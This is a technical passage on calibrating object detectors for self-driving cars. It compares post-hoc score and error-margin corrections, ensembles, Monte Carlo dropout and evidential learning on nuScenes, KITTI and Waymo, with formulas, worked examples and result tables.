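Post-hoc calibration corrects a trained detector's outputs without changing the detector. Engineers run the detector on labelled data that it did not train on, compare its scores and error margins with the actual results, and fit a small function that reduces the difference. The car then applies this function to every box. The detector makes fewer mistakes on its training data, so a correction fitted to that data would leave the scores too high elsewhere.

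Correction after training needs only the detector's outputs, so nobody has to retrain the detector or know how it works inside. The simplest correction has one parameter and the most flexible one in the nuScenes benchmark has about 1,400, while the detectors have millions. The same procedure also works for very different designs. When Kuzucu and colleagues applied it to 14 detectors for ordinary 2D images, the range of LaECE₀ (the gap between score and overlap) fell from 10.6–34.4% to 6.7–8.9%, and no detector's localisation-recall-precision error changed by more than 0.1 points.

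These corrections hardly change accuracy because they never rank a lower-scoring box above a higher-scoring one, and average precision depends only on the ranking. On the nuScenes benchmark, the camera detector's mean average precision was 38.25 before correction and 38.26 after.

### Three ways to correct a score

Temperature scaling divides the logit z by a constant T before the sigmoid turns it into a score:

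$$s'=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z/T}}$$

A box with a logit of 2 has a score of 0.88. Dividing the logit by T = 2 lowers it to 1 and the score to 0.73. If a closed detector outputs only the score s, the method still works because the logit can be computed as ln(s/(1 − s)).

The same temperature raises low scores. A logit of −2 becomes −1, which raises the score from 0.12 to 0.27. A temperature above 1 moves every score towards 0.5, and one below 1 moves them away from it. A score of 0.5 stays the same at any temperature, so no temperature can lower all the scores of a detector that is overconfident across the whole score range.

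Platt scaling adds a shift b to the scale a:

$$s'=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(az+b)}}$$

With a = 1 and b = −1, a logit of 2 becomes 1, as before, but a logit of −2 becomes −3, and its score falls from 0.12 to 0.05. Each score implies a ratio of correct to false boxes, and the shift b multiplies that ratio by e^b. A shift of −0.69 halves the ratio, which is the right correction for a district where real objects are half as common and nothing else differs.

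The earlier example of 100 boxes shows the difference between temperature scaling and Platt scaling. Sixty boxes have a score of 0.9 and a precision of 0.8, and forty have a score of 0.4 and a precision of 0.2, so both scores are too high. The best-fitting temperature is 1.4. It lowers 0.9 to 0.83 but raises 0.4 to 0.43, so D-ECE falls only from 0.14 to 0.11. Platt scaling with a = 1.07 and b = −0.95 lowers the scores to 0.8 and 0.2, which match the precisions, so D-ECE falls to 0.

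Isotonic regression assumes no formula for the curve. It looks for the non-decreasing function g that comes closest to the outcomes t (1 for a correct box and 0 for a false one) on the calibration data:

$$\min_{g}\sum_i\bigl(g(s_i)-t_i\bigr)^2\quad\text{where } g(s_i)\le g(s_j)\text{ whenever } s_i\le s_j$$

Suppose the calibration data contain equal numbers of boxes with scores of 0.80, 0.85, 0.88 and 0.95, and their precisions are 0.60, 0.74, 0.70 and 0.90. Isotonic regression fits a non-decreasing curve, which cannot follow the drop from 0.74 to 0.70, so it merges those two groups and gives both the average, 0.72. A box with a logit of 2, and therefore a score of 0.88, receives 0.72. The curve is a step function, so boxes on the same step become tied, which can slightly reduce accuracy. In one of Kuzucu's tests, isotonic regression lowered average precision from 44.1 to 43.7.

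Beemelmanns and colleagues choose the temperature and the Platt parameters by minimising the negative log-likelihood. For a single box this is −t log s′ − (1 − t) log(1 − s′), where s′ is the corrected score and t is 1 if the detection is correct and 0 otherwise. Kuzucu and colleagues replace t with the box's overlap with its label when the score should reflect how well the box is placed. They also leave out boxes with very low scores when fitting, because a detector produces so many that they would otherwise dominate the fit.

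Correcting the scores can change which boxes pass a fixed threshold. Suppose the car's tracker discards boxes with scores under 0.3. Before Platt scaling, it would keep all 100 boxes in the example. Afterwards, it would discard the 40 boxes whose score fell from 0.4 to 0.2, including eight real objects. Measured accuracy would be unchanged, but the car would track fewer objects. Kuzucu's procedure therefore chooses a new operating threshold after the correction.

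### Scaling the error margins

For the error margins, Feng and colleagues divide each variance by a constant, with a separate constant for each box parameter:

$$\hat{\sigma}^2=\frac{\sigma^2}{T}$$

Dividing the predicted variance by a temperature T above 1 makes the detector more confident, whereas temperature scaling with the same T lowers a score above 0.5. If a detector predicts a standard deviation of 0.3 metres and its errors are typically twice as large, T = 0.25 doubles the predicted deviation to 0.6 metres.

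The variance scaling factor that maximises the likelihood is the average of r², where r is the error of a box divided by its predicted standard deviation. One bad box can therefore have a large effect. If 99 boxes have an r of 1 and one has an r of 10, the average of r² is 1.99, and every standard deviation grows by 41%.

In *Overcoming the Limitations of Localization Uncertainty*, Kassem Sbeyti, Karg and colleagues (2023) looked for a scaling factor that is less sensitive to such boxes. They tested EfficientDet, a 2D camera detector with a variance head, on KITTI and BDD100K. Its intervals of one standard deviation were far too wide, containing 99% of true values instead of the expected 68%. They fitted the scaling factor by maximising the likelihood, by minimising the mean absolute difference between the predicted standard deviation and the size of the error, and by minimising the root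 mean square of that difference.

| Scaling factor fitted by | KITTI, calibration error | KITTI, negative log-likelihood | BDD100K, calibration error | BDD100K, negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.384 | 3.22 | 0.323 | 3.69 |
| Likelihood | 0.194 | 2.51 | 0.217 | 3.46 |
| Absolute difference | 0.047 | 3.14 | 0.026 | 4.72 |
| Root-mean-square difference | 0.088 | 2.79 | 0.074 | 6.43 |

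Fitting by either difference gave much better coverage than fitting by likelihood, but on BDD100K it made the likelihood worse than with no correction. This would happen if most errors were small and a few were very large, because variances that suit the typical error are far too small for the rare large ones. The likelihood fit makes the variances match the squared errors on average, so it is probably the safer choice for a Kalman filter, despite its higher calibration error. The corrected variances in the nuScenes benchmark may share the weakness of the fits by difference, because their correction factors minimise the miscalibration area (MCA).

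Isotonic regression can change the shape of the predicted distribution, which a single factor cannot do. For every box in the calibration data, Feng's version computes the true value's level, meaning the probability that the detector's distribution placed below it. The level is 0.5 if the true value equals the predicted mean. The method then fits a curve that maps each predicted level to the share of true values that actually fell below it.

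Suppose a detector places a car at 20 metres with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, which implies a 95% chance that the true distance is under 20.49 metres. If the detector's errors are twice as large as stated, only 79% of true values in the calibration data fall below their predicted 95% levels. The corrected 95% limit is the predicted level below which 95% of true values fell, here the 99.95% level, at 20.99 metres. The method needs plenty of data because few calibration boxes lie that far out.

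With enough calibration data, isotonic regression gives the right coverage at every confidence level, whatever distribution the errors follow. It can also correct a consistent bias, which a variance factor cannot, because the median of the corrected distribution can differ from the predicted mean. However, the result is usually no longer a normal distribution, so engineers would have to reduce it to a mean and a variance to use it in a Kalman filter. This would lose the corrected limits, because the filter would again treat the distribution as normal. In illustrating their method, Feng's group preferred variance scaling for position and used isotonic regression only for the class score.

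Kassem Sbeyti's group used isotonic regression, which fits a flexible curve, while keeping the predicted distribution normal. The curve maps the detector's predicted standard deviation to the average absolute error, which the detector then reports as its new standard deviation. On KITTI, this lowered the calibration error from 0.384 to 0.032. However, the new value is not quite a standard deviation, because the average absolute error of a normal distribution is only about 0.8 times its standard deviation.

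### Results on familiar data

The following results come from test data collected with the same sensors and in the same places as the calibration data, so they do not show how well a correction works after a shift.

Feng and colleagues split their KITTI validation data in half, fitted the corrections on one half and tested them on the other. Temperature scaling lowered the mean calibration error from 0.159 to 0.059, and isotonic regression lowered it to 0.011. For the cosine of the heading, one of the outputs in this average, temperature scaling lowered the error only from 0.092 to 0.079, while isotonic regression lowered it to 0.014. The cosine cannot exceed 1, so its errors for a car that points straight ahead all lie on one side, and no normal distribution fits them well.

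Temperature scaling and isotonic regression both still worked well with 1% of the calibration data, which is about 19 LiDAR scans with some 70 cars on the usual KITTI split. With 0.4%, or about 30 cars, isotonic regression became much worse, while temperature scaling still worked well. Isotonic regression needs more data because it fits a free curve with many values to estimate, rather than a single temperature.

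nuScenes is harder because it has ten classes. Beemelmanns's group fitted each correction in two ways. Global calibration fits one correction for all classes together, and class-wise calibration fits one for each class. The table gives D-ECE in percent.

| Correction | PETR (camera), global | PETR, class-wise | SECOND (LiDAR), global | SECOND, class-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 8.6 | 15.5 | 15.5 |
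| Temperature scaling | 7.9 | 5.3 | 10.1 | 7.8 |
| Platt scaling | 7.8 | 4.0 | 10.1 | 2.3 |
| Isotonic regression | 7.5 | 3.0 | 9.9 | 1.9 |

When all classes share one correction, the choice of method hardly matters. Isotonic regression uses about 330 parameters and does little better than temperature scaling, which uses one. Since the added flexibility helps so little, the shared correction must be what limits calibration.

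When classes are imbalanced, a global correction can reduce the calibration error over all boxes without reducing the average error per class. Suppose 900 car boxes and 100 traffic cone boxes all have a score of 0.6, and 70% of the cars but only 30% of the cones are correct. The overall precision is 0.66, so a global correction raises every score to 0.66. The cars' error falls from 0.10 to 0.04, but the cones' error grows from 0.30 to 0.36. The average over the two classes stays at 0.20, although the error over all boxes together falls from 0.06 to 0. Correcting each class separately would give scores of 0.7 for cars and 0.3 for cones.

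Part of the advantage of class-wise calibration also comes from the benchmark's equal weighting of classes. A metric that pooled all boxes would show a smaller one. Equal weighting is the better test for autonomous driving, because pedestrians and cyclists are less common than cars but matter at least as much.

The shift term was important once each class had its own correction. For the LiDAR detector, adding it to a class-wise temperature lowered D-ECE from 7.8% to 2.3%. It also helped in Kuzucu's tests on 2D images, lowering LaECE₀ on Cityscapes from 12.7% to 9.6%. Class-wise Platt scaling has only 20 parameters on nuScenes, compared with 1,364 for isotonic regression, and performs almost as well, so it seems the better choice where some classes have few labelled examples.

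None of these corrections reduced the camera detector's placement-aware error (LaECE) by much. Class-wise isotonic regression lowered it from 27.2% to 22.9%. Small gains are expected because the corrections match scores to precision, and many of this detector's boxes are correct but poorly placed.

The same pattern appears in the error margins. The next table gives the MCA in percent before correction, with one scaling factor per box parameter shared across classes, and with separate factors for each class.

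| Box output | PETR | PETR, global | PETR, class-wise | SECOND | SECOND, global | SECOND, class-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 4.4 | 4.0 | 1.7 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| Size | 4.6 | 5.1 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 5.5 | 1.9 |
| Heading | 11.4 | 9.7 | 8.1 | 14.6 | 7.5 | 6.0 |

A single global scaling factor made the size margins worse in both detectors, presumably because buses and traffic cones need different corrections. Heading stayed the worst-calibrated output, and rescaling cannot fit errors that come from confusing a car's front with its back.

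The factors are chosen to minimise MCA, so the joint test of the three centre coordinates is a more independent check. Its statistic, ideally 0, also improved, falling from 13.0 to 7.1 for the camera detector and from 13.2 to 7.3 for the LiDAR detector with class-wise factors.

### Using the box as well as the score

A correction can also take account of the box itself. Küppers and colleagues extended Platt scaling to include the position of the box's centre in the image and its width w and height h:

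$$z'=a_0z+a_1c_x+a_2c_y+a_3w+a_4h+b$$

Two boxes with the same score can now receive different corrections. This version treats each property separately, so small size has the same effect on the logit whatever the box's score. A second version lets the properties interact and has 61 parameters instead of six.

They tested the idea on half a dozen combinations of 2D detector and matching rule. For SSD, the version of D-ECE that bins boxes by score and size was 11.4% without correction. Ordinary Platt scaling lowered it only to 10.7%. Adding width and height lowered it to 8.4%, and letting them interact with the score lowered it to 5.6%. Some of the remaining error is noise, because the metric includes bins with as few as eight boxes. Adding position helped much less. The version that bins boxes by position fell from 8.3% to 6.1% with ordinary Platt scaling and to 6.0% with position added.

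Plain D-ECE can fail to reflect these gains, or even get worse, because errors in different parts of the image can cancel out. In an artificial example by the same group, a correction that uses only the score had a D-ECE of 1.1%. One that also uses position matched the precision far better across the image but had a D-ECE of 2.2%.

LiDAR boxes provide more information for correcting scores, since their size and distance are in metres and the points inside them can be counted. GACE, by Schinagl and colleagues, is a small network that computes a new score for each box a LiDAR detector reports. Its inputs include the old score, the box's position, size and heading, its distance from the sensor, and which side faces the sensor. It also uses the number and spread of the points in the box. For example, a box labelled as a person is less likely to be correct if it has no points near the head.

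The network also uses the distance, direction, relative heading and class of other detections within 40 metres. A half-hidden car is more plausible in a line of cars facing the same way. Training took less than ten minutes on one graphics card, and rescoring about 100 boxes takes two milliseconds.

GACE changes the ranking of the boxes, so it can change accuracy. On Waymo it raised SECOND's average precision from 65.7 to 71.7 for pedestrians and from 58.8 to 67.2 for cyclists, but only from 70.9 to 71.6 for vehicles. Schinagl's group calculated that the best possible rescoring, which would rank every correct box above every false one, would gain 10.7 points for pedestrians, 13.7 for cyclists and 4.0 for vehicles. GACE achieved more than half of the possible gain for pedestrians and cyclists without changing the boxes themselves. The gains were smaller for detectors that already use the individual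 points at each detection, such as PV-RCNN++, which gained 0.7 points for pedestrians.

These results show that scores from common LiDAR detectors leave out information that is easy to obtain. Schinagl's group measured only accuracy, so the results do not show whether GACE's scores are calibrated. They may be miscalibrated because GACE trains with the focal loss, which tends to pull scores away from the true probability, and because it learns from the detector's output on the detector's own training data, where false boxes are probably rarer than in new data. Engineers could fit a Platt or isotonic correction to GACE's scores afterwards, as with any other detector.

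Gilg, Teepe and colleagues (2023), in *Do We Still Need Non-Maximum Suppression?*, handle duplicate boxes by correcting their scores. They fit a correction that depends on a box's score and its largest overlap with any higher-scoring box. A box with a score of 0.8 that almost coincides with another at 0.9 is probably a duplicate, so the correction gives it a low score, whereas non-maximum suppression would delete it. They report better calibration than with the usual procedure and similar or better accuracy on a range of 2D detectors. The approach could help in crowds, where the boxes of two real pedestrians may overlap.

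### The challenge to training-time methods

Developers of training losses had usually compared them with temperature scaling and found it weak. Kuzucu and colleagues argue that these comparisons were unfair because the earlier studies fitted the temperature on a different dataset from the one used to train the detector. They used Objects365 for detectors trained on COCO, and BDD100K for those trained on Cityscapes. When Kuzucu's group fitted isotonic regression on Objects365, D-ECE on COCO rose from 12.8% to 14.2%. Fitting it on held-out COCO images reduced D-ECE to 1.3%, compared with 8.7% for Cal-DETR, the best of the training-time methods. Platt scaling did slightly better, at 0.9%.

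The earlier result also depended on the score threshold. Cal-DETR beat temperature scaling when the evaluation dropped boxes scoring below 0.30, the usual threshold. At the other thresholds Kuzucu's group tried, temperature scaling was clearly better, even though they had fitted it on Objects365.

A second objection is that the earlier studies trained Deformable DETR on Cityscapes with settings meant for COCO, although Cityscapes has about 3,000 training images and COCO about 118,000. Kuzucu's group trained the detector four times longer and on larger images.

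| Training on Cityscapes | D-ECE, ordinary detector | D-ECE, Cal-DETR | AP, ordinary detector | AP, Cal-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settings for COCO | 13.8 | 8.4 | 26.8 | 28.4 |
| Longer, larger images | 2.9 | 4.0 | 36.1 | 34.9 |

Proper training reduced the ordinary detector's calibration error far more than Cal-DETR had, and Cal-DETR's advantage disappeared. Much of the improvement reported for training losses on Cityscapes may therefore have come from starting with a poorly trained detector.

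Correcting scores after training also gave lower calibration error than training-time methods in 3D detection on clean nuScenes data. Class-wise isotonic regression reached a D-ECE of 3.0% for the camera detector and 1.9% for the LiDAR detector, while the lowest figures for the two training-time methods were 9.3% and 15.5%.

Post-hoc methods have an advantage in these comparisons because they use labelled images that methods that change the training loss do not use. This seems fair in practice, since the images are few and engineers need some held-out data anyway to choose a threshold. However, the results therefore compare two ways of building a system more than two ways of using the same data.

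A better reply from supporters of training-time calibration is that a correction based only on the score must give two boxes with the same score the same corrected score. Suppose 100 pedestrian boxes have a score of 0.8. Half are in full view, with a precision of 0.95, and half are partly hidden, with a precision of 0.65. The group as a whole is perfectly calibrated, so the correction leaves the scores unchanged, and the car treats the fairly doubtful detections like the near-certain ones. Scoring the two halves 0.95 and 0.65 would lower the Brier score from 0.160 to 0.138. Feng and colleagues concede that corrections fitted to a whole dataset do not guarantee better calibration for each detection.

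In Kuzucu's own results, such a correction left much of the error in place. On COCO, isotonic regression lowered LaECE₀, which compares averages within score bins, from 12.7% to 7.7%. LaACE₀, the average gap between each score and its own box's overlap, fell only from 27.1% to 23.1%.

However, the existing training losses are not much better at telling such boxes apart. A loss that was better at this should rank correct boxes above false ones more often and so raise average precision. On COCO, Cal-DETR raised average precision from 44.1 to 44.4, while another loss, BPC, lowered it to 43.6. Cal-DETR's LaACE₀ was 24.6%, worse than that of isotonic regression. GACE, which runs after training, improved ranking much more, although on different data.

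Correcting error margins by variance scaling requires a predicted variance, which a variance head supplies in the nuScenes benchmark. Once scaled for each class, that head beat a rule based on distance alone, which Beemelmanns's group fitted on the same calibration data and by the same measure. For the camera detector, the MCA for the centre was 1.7% with the scaled head and 2.4% with the rule; for the LiDAR detector, it was 1.5% and 4.7%. The head had learned something about individual objects that distance does not capture, and scaling made its margins the right size on average.

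The two approaches can also be combined for both scores and margins. On KITTI, after isotonic regression, the detector that Feng's group trained with the extra loss term had a mean calibration error of 0.005, compared with 0.011 for the one trained without that term.

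## Measuring what the model does not know

Variance heads and post-hoc corrections are both fitted to errors on familiar data, so their outputs need not change when an object is unfamiliar. The argument for estimating epistemic uncertainty is that the model's lack of knowledge is the main problem under shift. If so, a car needs an uncertainty estimate that rises for an unfamiliar object, such as a horse-drawn carriage, even if the sensor records it clearly.

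Feng, Rosenbaum and Dietmayer (2018), in *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*, found early evidence on KITTI that the two kinds of uncertainty behave differently. Their LiDAR detector estimated both for each vehicle detection. The aleatoric estimate, a variance predicted by the detector, grew with distance (a correlation of 0.54) but was only weakly related to how well the box fitted. The epistemic estimate was unrelated to distance (−0.03) but higher for badly fitting boxes. It was also often high for vans and trucks, which were rare in the training data, and for "ghost" boxes with no vehicle in them.

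### Comparing several networks

The usual way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to compare several networks that all fit the training data. Their outputs should be close where the data determine the answer, and chance differences between the networks should affect them more elsewhere. A deep ensemble trains the same design several times from different random weights. Monte Carlo dropout trains one network with dropout, then keeps dropout on at inference and runs the network several times, so that each pass switches off different parts.

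Suppose four networks all give an object a score of 0.5. They agree that the evidence is evenly balanced. If two give 0.95 and two give 0.05, the average is also 0.5, but now the networks disagree. Mutual information separates the two cases. It is the entropy of the average score minus the average entropy of the individual scores:

$$\mathrm{MI}=H(\bar{s})-\overline{H(s)},\qquad H(s)=-s\ln s-(1-s)\ln(1-s)$$

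In the first case this is 0.69 − 0.69 = 0, and in the second it is 0.69 − 0.20 = 0.49.

For a box coordinate, the total variance is the average of the variances that the networks predict (the aleatoric part) plus the variance of their position estimates (the epistemic part). If two networks place a car at 19.6 and 20.4 metres, each with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, the total variance is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25 square metres, which gives a standard deviation of 0.5 metres.

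The main drawback of running a detector many times on each scan is the computing time. Feng's 2018 detector made 40 passes per scan and processed 0.3 scans per second, while the LiDAR in nuScenes records 20 scans per second. *LiDAR-MIMO* (Pitropov, Huang and colleagues, 2022) reduced the computing time by fitting two detectors into one network. During training, the network receives the stacked bird's-eye feature maps of two different scans. It has two sets of outputs, and each is trained to detect the objects in its own scan. This encourages the network to develop two largely separate sub-networks. After training, both inputs are copies of the same scan, so a single pass yields two sets of boxes for one scene. *LiDAR-MIMO* used only two sub-networks because the detectors did not have the capacity for three.

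The table compares the methods on KITTI using PointPillars, a fast LiDAR detector. The last column shows the average gap between the predicted and observed probabilities for the box parameters.

| Method | Sets of boxes | Time per scan | mAP | Calibration error, box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1 | 36 ms | 62.4 | not measured |
| LiDAR-MIMO | 2 | 45 ms | 64.6 | 0.064 |
| Ensemble of two | 2 | 64 ms | 65.4 | 0.069 |
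| Dropout | 4 | 100 ms | 61.7 | 0.060 |
| Ensemble of four | 4 | 112 ms | 67.2 | 0.069 |

LiDAR-MIMO produced error margins about as good as those of the other methods, in less than half the time of dropout or the larger ensemble. The ensembles were the most accurate. With SECOND as the detector, the calibration errors were again similar (0.050 to 0.066). The ensemble of four raised mean average precision from 65.4 to 68.8, but LiDAR-MIMO raised it by only 0.1 points.

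These results are weaker evidence for epistemic uncertainty than they seem. Every sampled network also had a variance head, and the comparison has no baseline of one network with a variance head and no sampling, so it does not show how much the extra passes added to the margins. In the examples that Pitropov and colleagues illustrate, mutual information was at or near zero and the epistemic variance was low, which suggests that the variance heads accounted for most of the margins. The researchers also corrected the detectors with temperature scaling, on KITTI data of the same kind as the test data, before measuring the calibration errors. Because the test included nothing unfamiliar, there was little to make the networks' predictions differ.

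### Grouping the boxes

Averaging the outputs of several passes is simple for an image classifier, but a detector's lists of boxes can differ in length and order between passes, so the software must first match boxes that describe the same object.

Beemelmanns and colleagues group the boxes with DBSCAN, a clustering method that joins two boxes of the same class if they are close enough or if a chain of close boxes connects them. They delete any box left alone and average the boxes in each group.

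Chains cause problems when objects stand close together. Suppose six networks each detect two traffic cones, which stand at 0 and 0.5 metres along a kerb. They place the first cone at −0.15, −0.10, 0, 0, 0.05 and 0.20 metres, and the second at 0.30, 0.45, 0.50, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.65 metres. Correct grouping would give two cones at their true positions, each with a standard deviation of 0.11 metres. DBSCAN's result depends on the largest distance at which it joins two boxes.

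| Joining distance | Reported cones | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 m | four, at −0.13, 0.02, 0.48 and 0.63 m | about 0.02 m each |
| 0.10 m | three, at −0.04, 0.25 and 0.54 m | 0.07, 0.05 and 0.07 m |
| 0.15 m | one, at 0.25 m | 0.27 m |

With a grouping distance of 0.15 metres, the boxes at 0.20 and 0.30 metres link the two cones, and all twelve boxes merge into one cone located between them. No distance groups the boxes correctly, because the largest gap between boxes of the same cone (0.15 metres) is wider than the gap between the two sets (0.10 metres).

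Pitropov et al. used a stricter rule, keeping a group only if it contains more boxes than half the number of passes, here at least four. At a joining distance of 0.10 metres, this rule would delete the false cone in the middle and keep the other two. At 0.08 metres, it would delete all four groups, losing both real cones. The rule also removes false boxes that only one or two networks produce. On KITTI, the ensemble of four produced about 32,000 boxes that barely overlapped any object, compared with 47,000 for the single network.

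### Ensembles on crowded scenes

Beemelmanns's group tested dropout with six forward passes and an ensemble of six networks on clean nuScenes data. The table compares them with the detector without either method, which has a variance head. All figures are percentages.

| Measure | PETR, single | PETR, dropout | PETR, ensemble | SECOND, single | SECOND, dropout | SECOND, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
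| mAP | 38.3 | 36.9 | 33.2 | 54.5 | 51.8 | 50.8 |
| D-ECE | 8.6 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 15.5 | 16.5 | 16.0 |
| LaECE | 27.2 | 30.1 | 32.8 | 17.4 | 19.5 | 19.6 |
| MCA, centre | 4.4 | 35.9 | 28.9 | 4.7 | 31.6 | 23.1 |
| MCA, size | 4.6 | 42.1 | 38.1 | 4.6 | 40.4 | 39.3 |

Both methods did worse than the single network on every measure, and their error margins were far too narrow. If the errors are normally distributed, an MCA of 28.9% means they are about 2.9 times as large as predicted, and an MCA of 35.9% means they are about 4.4 times as large.

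The loss of accuracy suggests a problem in the grouping step, since each network in the ensemble should be about as accurate as the single detector. Combining four networks on KITTI raised accuracy by almost five points, but combining six on nuScenes lowered the camera detector's accuracy by five points. In one version of the test, doubling the ensemble from six to twelve lowered mean average precision further, from 27.5 to 23.5. Beemelmanns and colleagues attribute the loss to merged detections of neighbouring objects. KITTI tests only cars, pedestrians and cyclists, while nuScenes also includes traffic cones and barriers, which often stand in tight rows.

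Their own tests suggest that splitting one object's boxes into separate groups was also a problem. When they grouped boxes by the sum of coordinate differences, raising the joining distance from 0.70 to 1.05 improved the ensemble's accuracy from 22.7 to 27.9. A larger distance merges more neighbours, so accuracy should have fallen if merging were the main problem. Grouping by overlap gave better results, but two boxes for the same small object may hardly overlap, especially when a camera detector misjudges distance.

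The margins are probably narrow because the benchmark computes them only from the spread of the grouped boxes and leaves out the variances that the networks predict, which are the aleatoric part of the total variance. Six networks may place a distant car at nearly the same spot and all be wrong by a metre, since they were trained on the same data and receive the same five LiDAR points. Splitting narrows the margins further, because each group keeps only boxes that are close together. Merging neighbours cannot explain the narrow margins, because it widens the spread of a group, as it did with the two cones.

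Averaging also hides disagreement about whether an object exists. If two of six networks report a pedestrian with a score of 0.8 and four report nothing, the average over the two detections is 0.8, but it would be 0.27 if the four misses counted as zeros. Beemelmanns and colleagues found that the ensemble's scores were overconfident, and averaging only the detections would contribute to that.

The benchmark is therefore evidence against one way of combining boxes, and weaker evidence against ensembles in general. A fairer test would add the predicted variances to the spread, allow each network only one box per group and count missing boxes as zeros. It would also include unfamiliar data, where dropout and ensembles should help most, because Beemelmanns's results under corruption and in Singapore leave out both methods.

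Some designs avoid grouping. Feng's 2018 detector first proposes regions that may contain a vehicle, and applies dropout only in the later layers that score each region and fit its box. All 40 passes therefore use the same regions, so averaging the outputs for each region is as simple as for a classifier. *EvCenterNet* (Nallapareddy, Sirohi and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier method for 2D images that averages the outputs at each fixed anchor. A transformer detector with dropout could probably average the outputs of each object query across passes. This would fail if dropout changed which query detected an object, and it would not work for an ensemble, whose networks each learn their own queries.

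### Evidential learning

Evidential learning tries to estimate ignorance in one pass. Durasov, Mahmood and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation for 3D Object Detection via Evidential Learning*, apply it to detectors that divide the scene into a bird's-eye grid and predict, for each cell and class, the probability that an object's centre lies there. They replace that probability with two numbers, α and β, which both exceed 1. These define a Beta distribution, a distribution over possible values of the probability itself. Its mean and the stated uncertainty are

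$$\hat{p}=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta},\qquad U=\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}$$

One can think of α as evidence for an object and β as evidence against one. A cell with α = 9 and β = 1 has a probability of 0.9 and an uncertainty of 0.1. A cell with α = 90 and β = 10 has the same probability but an uncertainty of 0.01. An ordinary score would be 0.9 for both cells.

The labels say only whether a cell contains an object's centre (y = 1) or not (y = 0). The loss for a cell and class is the average log loss over the Beta distribution, with extra weights:

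$$L=y\,[\psi(\alpha+\beta)-\psi(\alpha)]\,(1-\hat{p})^{\gamma}+(1-y)\,[\psi(\alpha+\beta)-\psi(\beta)]\,\hat{p}^{\gamma}(1-\hat{y})^{\eta}$$

Here ψ is the digamma function. When α and β are whole numbers, ψ(α + β) − ψ(α) is the sum 1/α + 1/(α + 1) + … + 1/(α + β − 1). The weights with exponent γ reduce the influence of easy cells, as in the focal loss. The value ŷ is 1 at an object's centre and falls off around it, so the last factor reduces the penalty for a near miss. A second loss term pulls evidence for the wrong answer towards 1, which represents no evidence.

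This loss does not clearly train a network to assign higher uncertainty to unfamiliar inputs. For a group of similar cells of which 90% contain an object, the average loss before weighting is 0.38 with α = 9 and β = 1, and 0.33 with α = 90 and β = 10. More evidence always gives a lower loss for the same probability, so training keeps raising α and β on familiar data. The second term opposes this, but Durasov and colleagues give it a weight of only 0.0001, which changes the difference between the two losses by less than 0.001. The loss does not constrain the evidence for inputs unlike the training data, so the method works only if evidence happens to be lower there, which has to be tested.

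The designers tested the method on three detectors trained on nuScenes: a LiDAR-only version of FocalFormer, a version that uses both LiDAR and cameras, and DeformFormer, which uses LiDAR. To judge a whole scene, they averaged U over all cells and classes, then checked whether the average was higher for Waymo scenes than for nuScenes test scenes. They measured this with the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a random unfamiliar scene has a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

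| Uncertainty from | FocalFormer, LiDAR | FocalFormer, LiDAR and cameras | DeformFormer, LiDAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of ordinary scores | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Dropout | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Evidential learning | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.58 |

The first row supports estimating ignorance separately, because the ordinary scores from all three detectors indicated slightly more certainty in unfamiliar scenes than in familiar ones. Evidential learning did best with both versions of FocalFormer, while the ensemble did best with DeformFormer. The ensemble may have been at a disadvantage because its members differed only in the final layers that produce the grid of probabilities. Networks trained separately from the start could differ more.

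An AUC of 0.63 or even 0.77 is also modest for this task. Waymo's LiDAR has twice as many lines as nuScenes's, so counting the points in each scan would probably separate the datasets better. A subtler shift, such as a new city with the same sensors, would be a more useful test.

Durasov's group scores each box by the lowest uncertainty inside it and tests whether this score identifies boxes that overlap their label by less than 0.3. The AUC was 0.61 to 0.63 for the three detectors, compared with 0.57 to 0.59 for the best of six alternatives, including ensembles and dropout. The improvement is consistent but small. A randomly chosen bad box would still get a lower uncertainty score than a randomly chosen good box more than a third of the time.

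The third use is finding missed objects, which have no confidence score or error margin. An extra set of outputs covers only the cells where the detector gave a probability below 5%. The cells' features, probability and uncertainty are used to select the 15 places most likely to contain a missed object. With the LiDAR version of FocalFormer, only 24% of these places were within 4 metres of a missed object, and they covered only 11% of all missed objects. The best alternative reached 17% and 8%.

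Durasov's method applies only to the grid of probabilities, so it gives no error margins in metres. Nallapareddy and colleagues had earlier extended evidential learning to box sizes in 2D images. For an object's width, their network predicts four numbers that define a distribution over the mean and variance of a normal distribution. One of these, ν, acts like the number of observations used to estimate the mean, so quadrupling it halves the stated uncertainty of the width. A 3D detector could use the same construction for position, size and perhaps heading.

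### Ranking and calibration

AUC and average precision measure only ranking, so doubling or squaring every uncertainty would not change either one. Durasov and colleagues report ranking and retrieval measures for all three uses but no calibration error, so their results do not show whether the probability α/(α + β) matches the detector's precision, either on familiar data or after a shift.

Suppose a detector gives 200 boxes a score of 0.8, and an uncertainty measure marks half of them as unfamiliar. In a new city, precision is 0.7 for the marked boxes and 0.85 for the others. In heavy snow, it is 0.4 for the marked boxes and still 0.85 for the others. The measure ranks the two groups correctly both times, but the mark alone is not enough to work out the calibrated score for the marked boxes, which is 0.7 in the city and 0.4 in the snow.

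Uncertainty estimates only need to rank examples to be useful for choosing training data. Durasov's group had a detector label nuScenes scenes and used its uncertainty to decide which labels people should correct. They divided the human effort equally between the most uncertain scenes, the most uncertain boxes and likely missed objects. They then trained a second detector on the resulting labels and compared it with one that used the same amount of human labelling on randomly chosen scenes and left the automatic labels uncorrected.

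Using uncertainty to choose which automatic labels to correct raised mean average precision by 0.2 to 0.8 points across the three detectors and two labelling budgets. The LiDAR version of FocalFormer gained the most, rising from 63.2 to 64.0 with the larger budget. For DeformFormer with that budget, training only on the human labels gave 64.3. Adding uncorrected automatic labels lowered this to 61.0, and correcting the uncertain ones recovered only 0.5 points.

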